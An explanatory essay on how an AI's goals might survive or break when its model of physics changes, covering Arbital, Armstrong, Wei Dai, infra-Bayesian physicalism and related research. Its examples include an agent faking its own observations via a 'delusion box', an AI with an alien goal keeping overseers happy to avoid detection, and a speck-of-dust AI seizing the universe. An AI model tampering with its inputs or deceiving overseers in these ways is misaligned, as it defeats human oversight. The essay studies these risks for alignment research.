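The agent could ask its programmers what to do, but it would first need to know what a programmer is. If it has defined programmers as arrangements of carbon atoms, it may not be able to find any. Even an agent that can identify its programmers would have to ask them about borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

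A commenter on the Arbital page argued that the problem comes from the choice of example. The diamond goal is so simple that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, which everyone agrees wouldn't work for real values. An AI that had learned from experience what a programmer is could presumably repeat that learning process after the discovery. More likely, its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter granted that getting an agent to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, but thought this was a strange way to describe it.

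This is a strong objection to treating AIXI-atomic as a forecast, since no realistic AI would have a list of hypotheses that stopped at the physics of 1900. But the learning process would also have to carry the AI's goals over to the new model. An AI could learn what physicists now mean by "carbon" and still have a utility function that responds only to its old internal representation of carbon.

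If that can happen, more computation could cause it even without new physics. According to Arbital, a real AI would probably discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what lies beneath quarks.

### An AI that values immortal souls

AIXI-atomic fails because it can't believe the truth. In his 2014 email to Tegmark, Yudkowsky described an AI that can. Its hypotheses cover many kinds of natural universes, and its utility function identifies any immortal souls in each one and assigns them value. Suppose the function would detect every soul that existed. After studying the world, the AI concludes, as Yudkowsky does, that the universe probably contains no souls.

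Yudkowsky said that nobody could tell what this AI would do without knowing more about it, but that one obvious possibility was that it would base most of its choices on improbable universes containing hidden souls it can affect. Suppose it gives such universes a total probability of one in a million, and that in them plan A would save 10 souls and plan B would save 11. In all other universes both plans score zero, because there are no souls for the utility function to count. Plan B's expected score is therefore higher by a millionth of a point, so the AI would choose it even if, in the universe we almost certainly live in, plan B killed everyone and plan A killed nobody.

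Yudkowsky remarked that the utility function is stable even when the thing it values is missing from the new physics, so an AI that protects its goals would keep protecting this one.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, calls such goals warrantless. One example in the thesis is an AI that has to find the sister of someone who has no sister. Pärnpuu argues that this differs from the carbon case, where the new model describes the same thing in finer detail, and that the two need different solutions. This seems right, because "carbon" has an obvious meaning in nuclear physics, but a map like φ would have to attach the value of souls to something that isn't a soul. Some people might accept a substitute, such as conscious minds, but the AI's goal includes no instruction to do so.

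Pärnpuu also noted that none of this was yet a practical problem in 2016, because programmers could redesign a system by hand when its representation of the world had to change.

### How bad could a scrambled goal be?

In October 2011 Armstrong asked what would happen if a method like de Blanc's failed. He gave the example of a Newtonian AI that maximises pleasure over time and then learns about relativity, in which moving clocks run slow. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a person who lives for 80 years by their own clock lives for about 567 years by the clocks they left behind. If the AI measures how long pleasure lasts by the clocks left behind, it may try to accelerate happy people to enormous speeds. If it counts the pleasure people feel within a fixed period on those clocks, it may forbid them to move. The two readings agree almost perfectly at ordinary speeds.

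Armstrong then ranked the ways in which a crisis might turn out.

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can no longer understand the world | Very unlikely, since its own discoveries caused the crisis | None |
| Its goal is scrambled so badly that its actions can't affect how well it does | Unclear how likely | Low |
| Its goal is scrambled, but it can still pursue it | People may notice the change | Very high |
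| Its goal resembles the old one with a lot of noise | People will find the change hard to notice | Maximal |
| Its goal resembles the old one with a little noise | Some precautions built into the goal may survive | High |

In the second case, the new utility function might give very different scores to states of a gas that differ only in the positions of a few molecules. Armstrong expected such an AI to do nothing, because none of its actions would be better than any other.

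Commenters doubted that the supposedly harmless cases were harmless. One thought the AI would act for the sake of unlikely worlds in which it did have some influence, or gather resources to find out whether it had any. Armstrong replied that he meant a goal that was impossible to influence, not merely difficult, and that a plan that does good in one unlikely world may do harm in another. Another commenter answered that nothing is impossible for an AI that takes seriously the chance that its hardware is faulty. Another imagined an AI that wants only to move one speck of dust by a micrometer, on a distant planet that probably doesn't exist. It would still take over the universe in case the planet is there. Like the soul-valuing AI, this example suggests that a goal with almost no connection to the real world isn't necessarily safe.

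Another commenter accused Armstrong of picturing the AI as a confused human who spins around and falls over. An AI has many parts, and some of them might keep working competently after its main goal stopped guiding its actions. A program that manages the AI's memory, for example, might end up controlling the AI. A quiet shutdown would be a good outcome, but the designers would have to arrange it in advance, because an AI without a working goal would have no reason to shut itself down.

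The commenters also questioned whether people would notice if an AI's goal became completely alien. An AI about as clever as its overseers would see the advantage of keeping them happy, and it could do this just as well with a bizarre goal as with one slightly different from the original.

The most important objection to the typology concerns its starting point. One commenter argued that if designers specify an AI's prior and its utility function in the same ontology, the AI can never abandon that ontology. It will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, model the new observations in terms of the old ontology. Either way, its utility function still applies unchanged, though it may no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended. AIXI-atomic is this kind of agent, so its goal never gets scrambled and never needs to be translated. Armstrong's table therefore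 applies to agents like de Blanc's, which replace one model with another.

The same commenter thought it unlikely that anyone would build an AI with a hand-written ontology. In more realistic designs, the AI would have to extend its values to unfamiliar cases long before it faced an ontological crisis. If it did this well, it would very probably continue to do so. An AI that learns its values could practise on many small changes in its picture of the world. The main risk would then be a discovery much larger than any of these.

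### Why not give the AI a goal about its own inputs?

A goal about the agent's own inputs, such as AIXI's goal of maximizing reward, avoids the crisis because the inputs remain the same kind of thing whatever the world turns out to be made of. De Blanc rejected this solution because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world, and the reward is only a proxy for that. The agent might also manipulate the system that supplies the reward.

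Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the danger precise in 2011 with their "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose the agent can get a reward of 1 at every step by using the box, if the box exists, and an average of r by acting honestly. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists, using it is worth at least P. Ring and Orseau argued that not using it is worth at most

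r × P + (1 − P)

When r is 0.8, the agent chooses the box once it is about 83 per cent sure that the box exists, and it can become as sure as it likes by exploring. New physics could never make such an agent's goal undefined, but the agent might well learn from it a better way to build a box.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* tries to avoid both problems. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, selecting the program that best combines short length with a good fit to the evidence. It then computes utility from the states inside that model. Since the designers can't know in advance what the model will look like, they write the goal as a description that the agent has to match to something in the model. For example, they could give the agent John Smith's name and photograph and instruct it to keep him healthy.

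In Hibbard's first example, the world has three on/off variables that follow a regular pattern with occasional random slips. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. The two visible variables cycle through seven steps, which two variables can't do alone, so the agent can infer that there is a hidden one. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, but it doesn't, because it would then miss the random slips and guess less accurately. In a second example, the agent scores 0.875 on average if it leaves its observations alone and 0.5 if it fakes them.

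Hibbard acknowledged that these two examples are not a general proof. He also noted that in a world without randomness, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing. But the examples show that an agent can have a goal about something it never observes and still have a reason to keep its senses accurate.

The danger of an ontological crisis returns when the agent tries to match the description. In the first example, the goal refers to "the environment variable that is not observed". If the agent learned that there were two such variables, or none, it wouldn't know what to guess. Hibbard said that such an agent may fail, or may keep studying the world in the hope of finding a match. He expected human designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that would work. But in the same paper he wrote that nobody can prove any limit on what an agent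 will do, because our knowledge of the laws of physics isn't settled.

### Which concepts are sure to carry over?

The structure of the physical world may make some concepts more likely than others to carry over to a new model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be certain that its concepts will have counterparts in another agent's model. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different hidden variables. If Alice is an AI's old model and Bob is its new one, the question is whether the new model must contain enough information to recover the old concept.

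They prove that Alice has this guarantee if and only if her concept meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the value of the concept, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. (Bob's hidden variable has to meet this condition too.)
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the value of the concept, and so is X₂ alone.

Any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's variable. Each of them determines Alice's concept, so the concept is part of what they share, and Bob's variable must determine it too. This redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. If the one he used didn't determine Alice's concept, nobody could recover the concept from his model. The result holds approximately when the conditions are approximately true.

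Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring either one. Once we know the temperature, we can't learn anything more about one region from the details of the other. By this argument, quantum mechanics is less of a problem for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent than it seemed. If the agent's new model makes the same predictions about the two regions as the old one did, the new model will still contain the temperature in some form.

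The theorem doesn't tell the agent how to find it. It also assumes that the two models agree about X₁ and X₂, but a new theory usually replaces an old one because it predicts something different. The models can disagree about other things, so the guarantee can still hold after a discovery in particle physics that doesn't change predictions about ordinary gases.

Not every concept meets the conditions, and in some worlds none does. "Person" may approximately meet them now, because we can usually tell from a face or a voice that somebody is there. It would stop meeting them if a discovery made it easy to produce faces and voices with nobody behind them, or minds that have no face or voice.

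## Can values be stated so that they hold under any physics?

A designer might avoid the rebinding problem by leaving physics out of the goal. In the 2013 thread, JGWeissman proposed defining "human" by a computation or a high-level pattern instead of by particles. A person would then be anything that processes information in the right way, and if the AI discovered something new beneath atoms, it would only learn new ways for people to exist. Yudkowsky called this the obvious line of attack.

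Chess is already defined without reference to what the board and pieces are made of. People play the same game on a wooden board, on a screen or by post, so no discovery about wood could show that nobody has ever played it.

The philosopher David Chalmers defended a similar view of physical objects in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003). He argued that if we found out we had always lived in a computer simulation, tables and hands would still exist, contrary to a common view, and we would have learned what they are made of. Tables are made of atoms, and the atoms would be made of computational processes in some outer world. Physicists had already found that a solid table is mostly empty space, and people did not conclude that there were no tables.

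AIXI-atomic, the diamond maximiser, stops valuing our diamonds once it concludes that our world is a simulation. If it had Chalmers's concept of a diamond, it would keep making them here.

Chalmers's argument has limits. If the simulation started last week or covers only one city, many beliefs about the past or about distant places would be false, and some of the people an AI thought it had helped would never have existed. The argument is also about what words such as "table" refer to, and an AI's goal may be narrower than the ordinary word. An AI that values only unsimulated people would lose what it values, just as the AI that values immortal souls does. The argument gives designers reason to think a goal of the right kind could survive, but they would still have to write such a goal.

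### Which physical processes run a given computation?

An AI that defines "human" as a computation has to decide whether a given physical process runs that computation. Philosophers disagree about how to decide this, and some have argued that there is no objective answer. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, which is a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. John Searle made a similar point with the example of a wall that runs a word processor.

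Putnam's argument can be illustrated with a machine that alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. In the same time, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, because its molecules never stop moving. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", it has gone through the same sequence as the machine. If that is enough to count as running the machine's computation, the rock can run any computation we like, including a happy human life.

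An AI that accepted such a loose standard would conclude that everything it wanted was already happening in every rock. It would therefore have no reason to prefer one action to another, or to keep alive the people it was built to help.

Chalmers replied in 1996 that to implement a computation, a system must match the actual sequence of states and also be such that it would have behaved correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. A real word processor would have displayed a different letter if someone had pressed a different key, but the wall would not. He found that this condition was still too weak for simple automata, because a rock that contains something like a clock and a dial can meet it. He therefore also required the computation's states to have separate parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

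This rules out the rock, but it makes the definition depend on how finely the designers divide up a person. If they require a counterpart for every neuron, they exclude a being who thinks and feels as we do but has a differently built brain. If they require only a few large parts, a crude imitation may meet the definition.

Even under a strict definition, a discovery might also reveal far more instances of what an AI values than its designers expected. Suppose an AI's goal is to have at least 10 billion human lives going well, and it learns that the universe contains that many on distant planets. It has met its target and has no further reason to protect anyone on Earth. An AI that values the average human life would still care about people here, but they would now make up a tiny part of the average. For an AI that values the sum of all lives, the distant people make no difference to its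 choices as long as it can't affect them. Before the discovery, all three goals could have led to the same actions.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

A high-level pattern can also fail to settle a case because nobody knew the case existed. Before neutrons were discovered, nobody had reason to specify how many a carbon atom should have. A diamond maximiser that learns nuclear physics finds that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more neutrons than usual. These atoms form the same chemical bonds but are heavier, and the maximiser's old goal doesn't specify whether they count.

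Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something we should care about a great deal. People were used to valuing whole human minds, and then learned that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share. A chimpanzee can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, the kind that lets us put one sentence inside another. We could know every fact about its brain and still disagree about how much the chimpanzee matters. If an AI redefines "person" in terms of brain parts, its new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, even if nobody intended it to settle the question.

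The same thing can happen in a definition that looks purely technical. Arbital suggests writing a program that searches the AI's model for anything with the structure of carbon, and running it again whenever the model changes. In its example, the program looks for an object made of six each of three kinds of smaller things, evidently electrons, protons and neutrons, and bound to four similar objects. But only carbon-12 has six neutrons, so the search would miss carbon-14, and also carbon-13, which makes up about 1 per cent of natural carbon. Since an atom counts as diamond only if its four neighbors are carbon too, about 5 per cent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would fail the test.

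For diamonds this hardly matters. A similar slip in a definition of "person" might exclude one human being in twenty.

Arbital also considers identifying diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This needs no list of parts, but Arbital credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with finding a strange weakness in it. An advanced AI might come to believe that distant superintelligences are running simulations of AIs like itself. It couldn't tell whether it was in one, so the most probable cause of its pictures might be whatever the superintelligences chose.

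When a search finds several possible matches for what an AI's goal refers to, Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of pursuing a weighted mixture of all the matches. It also recommends that the AI treat what its goal refers to as a historical fact, because an AI that thought the matter was still open might change the world so that its search found something easier to produce.

### Defining loss over computations

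The most ambitious attempt to state goals independently of physics is infra-Bayesian physicalism (Kosoy and Appel, 2021). Kosoy and Appel started from the same difficulty as de Blanc and, like him, considered giving each theory of physics a map back to the terms of the original goal. But they found that such a map makes some absurd theories easy to state, such as one in which a fundamental constant of nature doubles if all the paperclips are red.

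This matters because their agent favors simple theories. Suppose a theory already contains a translation into paperclips, and the exception about red ones adds only 20 bits. Under the universal prior, the theory with the exception starts with about a millionth of the weight of the theory without it. If the exception had to be described in terms of particles alone, it might take thousands of bits, and the theory containing it would have negligible weight.

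Kosoy and Appel therefore define the agent's loss, a score it tries to keep low, over computations instead of physical states. The definition has three parts.

- Γ is the set of "computational universes". Each member gives an output for every program, and most members are wrong about some of them. One might have a program for 7 × 9 return 63, and another might have it return 16.
- Φ is the set of possible physical universes. Every theory can have a different Φ.
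- A hypothesis is a joint belief about Γ and Φ, which describes how the outputs of programs go together with physical events.

From each hypothesis, the agent works out which facts about computations the physical universe depends on. These facts form a set α, containing every member of Γ that is compatible with what happens physically. If all the members of α agree that 7 × 9 is 63, then something in the universe has computed it. If they disagree, nothing has. As *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains, this would mean that nobody had ever worked out the sum or arranged 63 objects in a grid of 7 by 9. The agent's loss is then

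L(γ, α)

where γ is the true member of Γ. Φ doesn't appear in the formula, so when a new theory replaces Φ, the loss function remains defined.

The step from a hypothesis to α is called the bridge transform. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained the idea behind it, which is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output. This is related to Chalmers's reply to Putnam, since both tests depend on what would happen in circumstances that may not arise. A rock would presumably look the same whatever a word processor's output was, so it isn't running one.

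The test can also give a partial answer. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is either green or red. The lamp has a 90 per cent chance of being green if the output is 0, and a 20 per cent chance if it is 1. The distance between the two distributions is 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. The probability that the universe isn't running the program can then be at most 0.3, by a theorem of Kosoy and Appel's.

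"Infra-Bayesian" describes how the agent handles uncertainty. The agent uses a set of probability distributions, where an ordinary Bayesian agent uses one, and chooses the action with the best worst case over the set. It needs this kind of uncertainty about the outputs of programs because an agent already certain that 7 × 9 is 63 could not meaningfully ask what the world would look like if the answer were 16. With a single distribution, the test for whether a program is running would conclude that nearly every program is always running.

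### What the physicalist agent cares about

To build a diamond maximiser of this kind, designers first choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond. The agent's goal is for the universe to run computations that simulate this theory and contain a lot of diamond. If our world turns out to have a different fundamental physics, the agent can still check whether the world is running those computations. Kosoy and Appel think human values are similar. Most of what we value concerns people and their relationships, so the loss function could use some "theory of people" that is implicit in our brains, though nobody has written this theory down.

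The designers also have to choose between definitions that agree in our universe but disagree in others. For example, they could define diamond by its chemical properties or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. Kosoy and Appel say there is no single right choice. The designers therefore face the carbon-14 question again, but they answer it in advance, perhaps without noticing.

More oddly, the agent doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist paperclip maximiser wants the universe to run a simulation containing many paperclips. Kosoy also agreed with Filan that the agent's preferences could hardly distinguish a quantum universe that simulates a classical one from a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. The agent also couldn't want chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum.

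This indifference makes the goal robust, and many people would accept it for minds. If a simulated person thinks and feels, then moving everybody into a simulation might not harm them. But someone who wants to save a forest may not be content with a program that models one. If human values include some things that have to be physical, then stating those values as a purely computational goal changes them even before any new physics is discovered.

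Kosoy said that under the theory, the number of copies of a computation doesn't matter, because there is no clear way to count them. Two servers in different rooms may look like two copies, but the count is less clear if the servers are side by side, or if one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. On this view, an AI that discovered a billion exact duplicates of a person would value them no more than one. It would also see no loss if one of two exact duplicates were destroyed while the other continued, though the people concerned might disagree.

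In a comment on the post, Kosoy wrote that the theory solves the problem of ontology identification by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology. This is a substantial assumption, and it probably doesn't cover every conceivable physics. If our universe allowed hypercomputation, it might contain processes that correspond to no ordinary program, and a goal defined over the outputs of ordinary programs could not refer to them directly.

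### Why the agent couldn't object to suffering

Under the original theory, an agent can never prefer that a program not run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, and Kosoy called it "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing" about the theory.

The principle holds because the agent can become certain that the universe is running a given program but can never rule it out, since a more detailed physics might reveal hidden computations. Kosoy's example was something beneath quantum fields that encodes large numbers of suffering humans.

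Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 100 if a program that simulates torture runs, and 0 if it doesn't. Plan A leaves the program off, and plan B starts it. Plan B guarantees a loss of 100, but the worst case under plan A is also 100, because the program might be running somewhere unseen anyway. An agent that looks only at worst cases is therefore indifferent between the two plans. If it wanted the program to run, it would choose B, because only B guarantees that the program runs.

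For a monotonic agent, destroying the universe is always the worst outcome, and creating another world can never make things worse overall. Most people can imagine a world so bad that it would be better if it didn't exist. Such an agent can't represent this preference, so it can't have fully human values in any physics.

Kosoy and Appel listed several possible responses: humans may not be perfect physicalists, since they evolved without needing to be; something may be wrong with the mathematics; or perhaps we should accept the principle, strange as it is. They also considered that people who would rather die than suffer might, in effect, have a prior under which death isn't final. None of these ideas helps an engineer who wants an AI to avoid causing pain.

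*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changes the bridge transform so that it starts from the possibilities in which the universe records as little as possible about computations. An agent can now be certain that a program isn't running, and can prefer that it not run.

A drawback of this change is that narrowing a hypothesis can now add new possibilities about which programs are running, which could never happen in the original version. The 2025 post gives an example with only one possible physical state and a program with two possible outputs. Under the new method, an agent that knows nothing about how the state and the program are related confidently concludes that they have no connection, so the program isn't running. If the hypothesis then narrows to a single output, the agent concludes that the program is running.

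The original agent couldn't act against any suffering because it could never rule out hidden suffering. The new agent can act, but in this example it treats ignorance as evidence that there is no hidden suffering, which would be bad in an AI exploring unfamiliar physics.

Both versions are pure theory. The definitions use finite sets, and the biggest remaining gap, according to the 2025 post, is the missing connection to learning theory. Without that connection, nobody can prove how well such an agent would perform while still learning which physics is true. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the framework to a real physical theory, but calls it "still somewhat tentative". So far, the programme has produced a precise statement of what a goal independent of physics might look like. Working out the mathematics has also revealed problems that are not apparent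 from the phrase "define humans by a computation".

### Extending a concept one case at a time

Armstrong took a different approach, which he calls concept extrapolation. The AI should notice when a concept that worked in its old model starts to lose its clear meaning in a new one, which he calls model splintering, and then extend the concept as people would want, rather than rely on a definition meant to work in every world.

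Suppose that in a set of training photographs, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" printed on it and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD". A classifier can get all of these right by reading the word or by looking at the face, but the two rules give different answers for a smiling face with "SAD" printed on it. An AI using concept extrapolation should keep both rules as candidates, recognize that the training data fit both, and ask a person or act cautiously. CCC's paperclip maker could have done the same with metal and ice.

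The method assumes that the AI will include the right rule among its candidates and notice when the candidates disagree. Noticing is harder than it sounds. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog's body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all look healthy, but it couldn't digest ordinary food, because the molecules in food would have the wrong handedness. It would starve, and an owner who had never heard of this problem wouldn't know why. A mirrored diamond would be as good as before. The AI can't tell from geometry alone that mirroring is harmless to a diamond and fatal to a dog. It has to know what people value in each.

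Another argument is that a fully reliable method would need too much information. If a method learned from a limited set of labelled cases, never wrongly answered "yes", and could always answer at least one case outside the set, we could add its new answers to the training data and run it again. Repeating this would eventually answer every case, however strange, including those that depend on the finest details of human values. A small set of simple examples seems unlikely to contain that much information, so either no such method exists or it gets the information from somewhere else.

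Critics replied that the AI doesn't need to decide every case. It could label some of them ambiguous and steer towards futures in which the answer is clear. We can make sure that nobody is trapped in a burning building without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person. This seems a sensible policy as long as clear futures are available. But an AI might discover that the world is already full of ambiguous cases, as people did when they learned more about animal minds. Doing nothing would then also be a decision about how to treat them.

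### Do separately trained networks form the same concepts?

If different learners arrive at the same concepts without being told to, designers might not have to define "person". Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents gives one reason to hope that learners will converge in this way, but it doesn't establish that real networks form the same concepts.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, and collected evidence for this. In one test, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten others that each network represented as most similar, then measured how much the lists from two networks overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists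 overlapped with those of the vision models.

The best score was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists. With roughly a thousand items, chance alone would give about 0.01. So the agreement was real, but on average the networks shared fewer than two neighbors out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was mostly noise or a sign that the networks represented the world quite differently.

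A 2025 study, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found closer agreement between models that all work with text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a program to translate one model's numerical representations of texts into another's, without ever showing it the same text in both forms. For some pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct representations, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. This worked only because the two sets of representations had similar shapes.

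Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) were more critical in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Networks still agreed about which items were close neighbors, but not about the distances between them. This difference could be serious for a maximiser, since two AIs might agree that a person is more like a chimpanzee than like a stone but disagree completely about how much more.

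Even perfect agreement in these tests would be weak evidence that a concept would survive a change of physics. The networks learn from pictures and texts that come from the same world, and often from the same websites, so they could all share a concept that works only in that world. If two networks agree on whether something is a person in 3,000 randomly chosen ordinary cases, we can be about 95 per cent confident that they disagree in fewer than one in a thousand such cases. But we can't infer from this how often they would disagree about copied or simulated minds, because the sample couldn't have included any.

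Agreement between learners also doesn't make them right. If someone had trained a hundred networks on the chemistry textbooks of 1900, they might all have represented carbon in nearly the same way, but none would have represented carbon-14, which was then unknown.

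## Do people keep their values when their picture of the world changes?

People have lived through several large changes in physics, and most of them seem to have kept caring about much the same things. Both sides of the 2013 thread appealed to this, but they disagreed about why it happened and what it implies for machines.

Armstrong accepted that Yudkowsky would not start hurting people if he found he could violate the laws of physics. He thought this was because evolution had helped shape Yudkowsky's values. Genetic algorithms, programs that repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best ones, often work even when nobody has stated the problem properly. Armstrong expected values that arose by selection to be robust in the same way. A designed utility function, by contrast, rests on formal descriptions, and if one of their premises is false, the AI's values may change completely.

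Yudkowsky replied that evolution is nearly the opposite of robust. It is slow and stupid, and it doesn't copy its goal into the creatures it produces. Its solutions fail in environments too different from the ancestral ones, because it does no abstract reasoning.

Armstrong conceded that evolution was not achieving its "goal" through Yudkowsky, but insisted that something messy was working, since Yudkowsky was altruistic without a full theory of altruism or human worth. He also said that if people who didn't understand friendliness had to build an AI, he would want them to use reinforcement learning or evolutionary methods, because these have some chance of finding the right values and a wrong formal definition has none.

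Yudkowsky and Armstrong could both be right, because Yudkowsky is discussing how to give an agent the intended values, and Armstrong mostly discusses keeping values the agent already has.

Armstrong had little evidence for his part of the argument. Nobody has a formally specified AI of human ability to compare with people, and the claim that Yudkowsky would behave well after a violation of physics is only a prediction. Another commenter thought genetic algorithms cope well with slow changes in their environment but not with dramatic ones.

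### Have people ever translated their values?

The cryptographer Wei Dai had argued two months earlier, in *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), that people have not solved this problem. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains household objects, people and pets, and its utility function is written in those terms. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function needs objects with shapes and colors as input, and the new model provides none.

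Wei Dai thought that people's values also depend on an everyday model, in which the world consists of oneself, other people and mere matter. In that model, pain is like a label attached to a person. Particle physics has no labels for pain or for oneself, so an AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could even be selfish.

On this account, people who learn physics keep their old model and preferences rather than restating their values in terms of physics, and they add some rules for consulting physics when it is useful. An engineer may use quantum mechanics to design a scanner but never think of her family as a quantum system. Wei Dai called this "rather clever", because nobody has to decide which patterns of particles are pain. But he doubted that it would work in a future where people have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds.

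Yudkowsky was more hopeful. In his 2014 email to Tegmark, he pointed out that we discovered brains are made of neurons and still have an intuitive grasp of what it means for people to be happy. So it didn't seem impossible to him that a mind could keep its values through such a discovery. He expected an AI to learn its values in terms of high-level things such as people, and to have a rule for reattaching those values when its way of representing people changed.

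Wei Dai commented that Yudkowsky and de Blanc both seemed to assume that people can already resolve ontological crises, in which case researchers would only have to find out how people do it. Dai thought people lack this ability, at least in a general form that would suit an AI, so the AI's designers would have to solve a hard philosophical problem themselves.

The neuron example is compatible with both views. It shows that people can learn what underlies something they value and keep valuing it, which is roughly the point Yudkowsky used it to make. But neuroscientists still recognize happiness from faces, words and their own feelings, as everyone else does, so they haven't had to restate its value in terms of neurons.

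The human arrangement might be worth copying even if it isn't a translation. According to Arbital, a realistic AI would probably have a map of the world with several levels, so that it thinks about wings when designing an airplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. If its values referred only to the upper levels, many discoveries about the lower ones might not affect them. Arbital adds that nobody has yet proposed a formal theory of how to reason with such maps. Like people, such an AI would also have trouble with cases that don't fit the upper levels.

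A commenter on Wei Dai's post argued that people's preferences already apply to the physical world. The world determines a person's mental map, and the map determines their judgments, so the two steps together assign the world a value, whatever it is made of. This is a neat solution for ordinary cases, but the map can be wrong. If I mistake a waxwork for a person, this method gives the waxwork a person's value, and I wouldn't want an AI to treat that as my real preference.

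People sometimes feel that a discovery has taken away what they care about. Arbital attributes the despair some feel at a universe of "mere atoms" to human desires having evolved together with particular mental representations, such as the way we use empathy to represent other people. A picture of atoms doesn't trigger those desires. One commenter described two weeks of depression after losing the belief that the universe has meaning, which ended when the commenter decided that being built to care was reason enough to care. Another said they had no trouble eating apples after learning that apples are made of atoms.

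Neither commenter had to work out a translation to go on living normally. Wei Dai raised the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. He wrote that many people dislike arbitrary moral choices, and that evolution put our everyday model of the world together so haphazardly that there may be no principled way to carry values over from it.

### More than one translation may fit

Another commenter thought there were too many possible translations, since many different goals would still lead the robot to collect change in its old surroundings, if that is all we require. In the discussion of Tegmark's essay, someone else made a similar point about people. They argued that there are several ways to identify "myself" and "others" in particle physics, and we don't have to use any particular one, so the old utility function doesn't determine which actions we prefer until we choose an interpretation.

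Suppose the 1,000 voters of a town believe that everyone's views should count equally, and one of them makes 2,000 copies of herself. If every mind has a vote, she and her copies have 2,001 votes out of 3,000 and can win any election if they agree. If only the original voters have a vote, 2,000 thinking beings have none. The two rules gave the same result in every election before the copying, and the townspeople's old values may not determine which to use now. An AI could then adopt either rule without misunderstanding what they had valued. Designers who cared which rule it used would have to choose one themselves.

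Tegmark told Wei Dai that whether people can "solve" ontological crises depends on what "solve" means. De Blanc's corridor arguably has a best answer, but if a discovery shows that a goal was confused from the start, there may be no behavior that counts as a solution. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers for usually choosing examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want, and offers one that its author wouldn't know how to resolve.

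### What people keep after losing their religion

The LessWrong wiki gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. The believer's goals suddenly seem obsolete, and the person has to rebuild them. Wei Dai thought this was a mild case at most, because someone who stops believing in gods still has a model of the world that contains themselves, other people and matter.

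One commenter objected that the loss would be enormous for someone who put avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, or who derived every duty from God's will. Wei Dai doubted that anyone really has such values. Someone who did would presumably keep acting as if God existed, because the probability of God's existence would never fall to zero. The AI that values immortal souls has the same problem. He suspected that believers who describe their ethics this way also care about many other things, and fall back on those if they lose their faith.

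*Religious residue* (2021), by Daryl Van Tongeren of Hope College and colleagues, compared people who had left a religion with current believers and with people who had never been religious. The team first surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about a fifth of whom had left a religion. On measures such as how helpful people said they were, current believers scored highest, former believers next and people who had never been religious lowest.

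A second study, with 1,626 people from the same places, also measured behavior. Participants could give part of their payment to the charity Save the Children. Current believers gave the most and those who had never believed gave the least, with former believers again in between. The pattern was less clear for volunteering. Participants could offer 5 to 15 minutes of extra work, and among those who did, current believers offered more time than either of the other groups.

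The last study used yearly surveys of 31,604 people in New Zealand. Religious people were about twice as likely to do voluntary work as non-religious people. In any given year, volunteers who left religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

*People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) raised two doubts about these results. Participants in the first two studies answered questions about religion before the other measures, which might have prompted current and former believers to present themselves as more generous. Van Tongeren thought this unlikely because participants had answered many different questions. Young also suggested that volunteering may be part of a person's identity whether or not they are religious. If 20 per cent of volunteers stop every year whatever they believe, 80 out of 100 volunteers who leave religion will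 still be volunteering a year later, even if their religious past has no effect.

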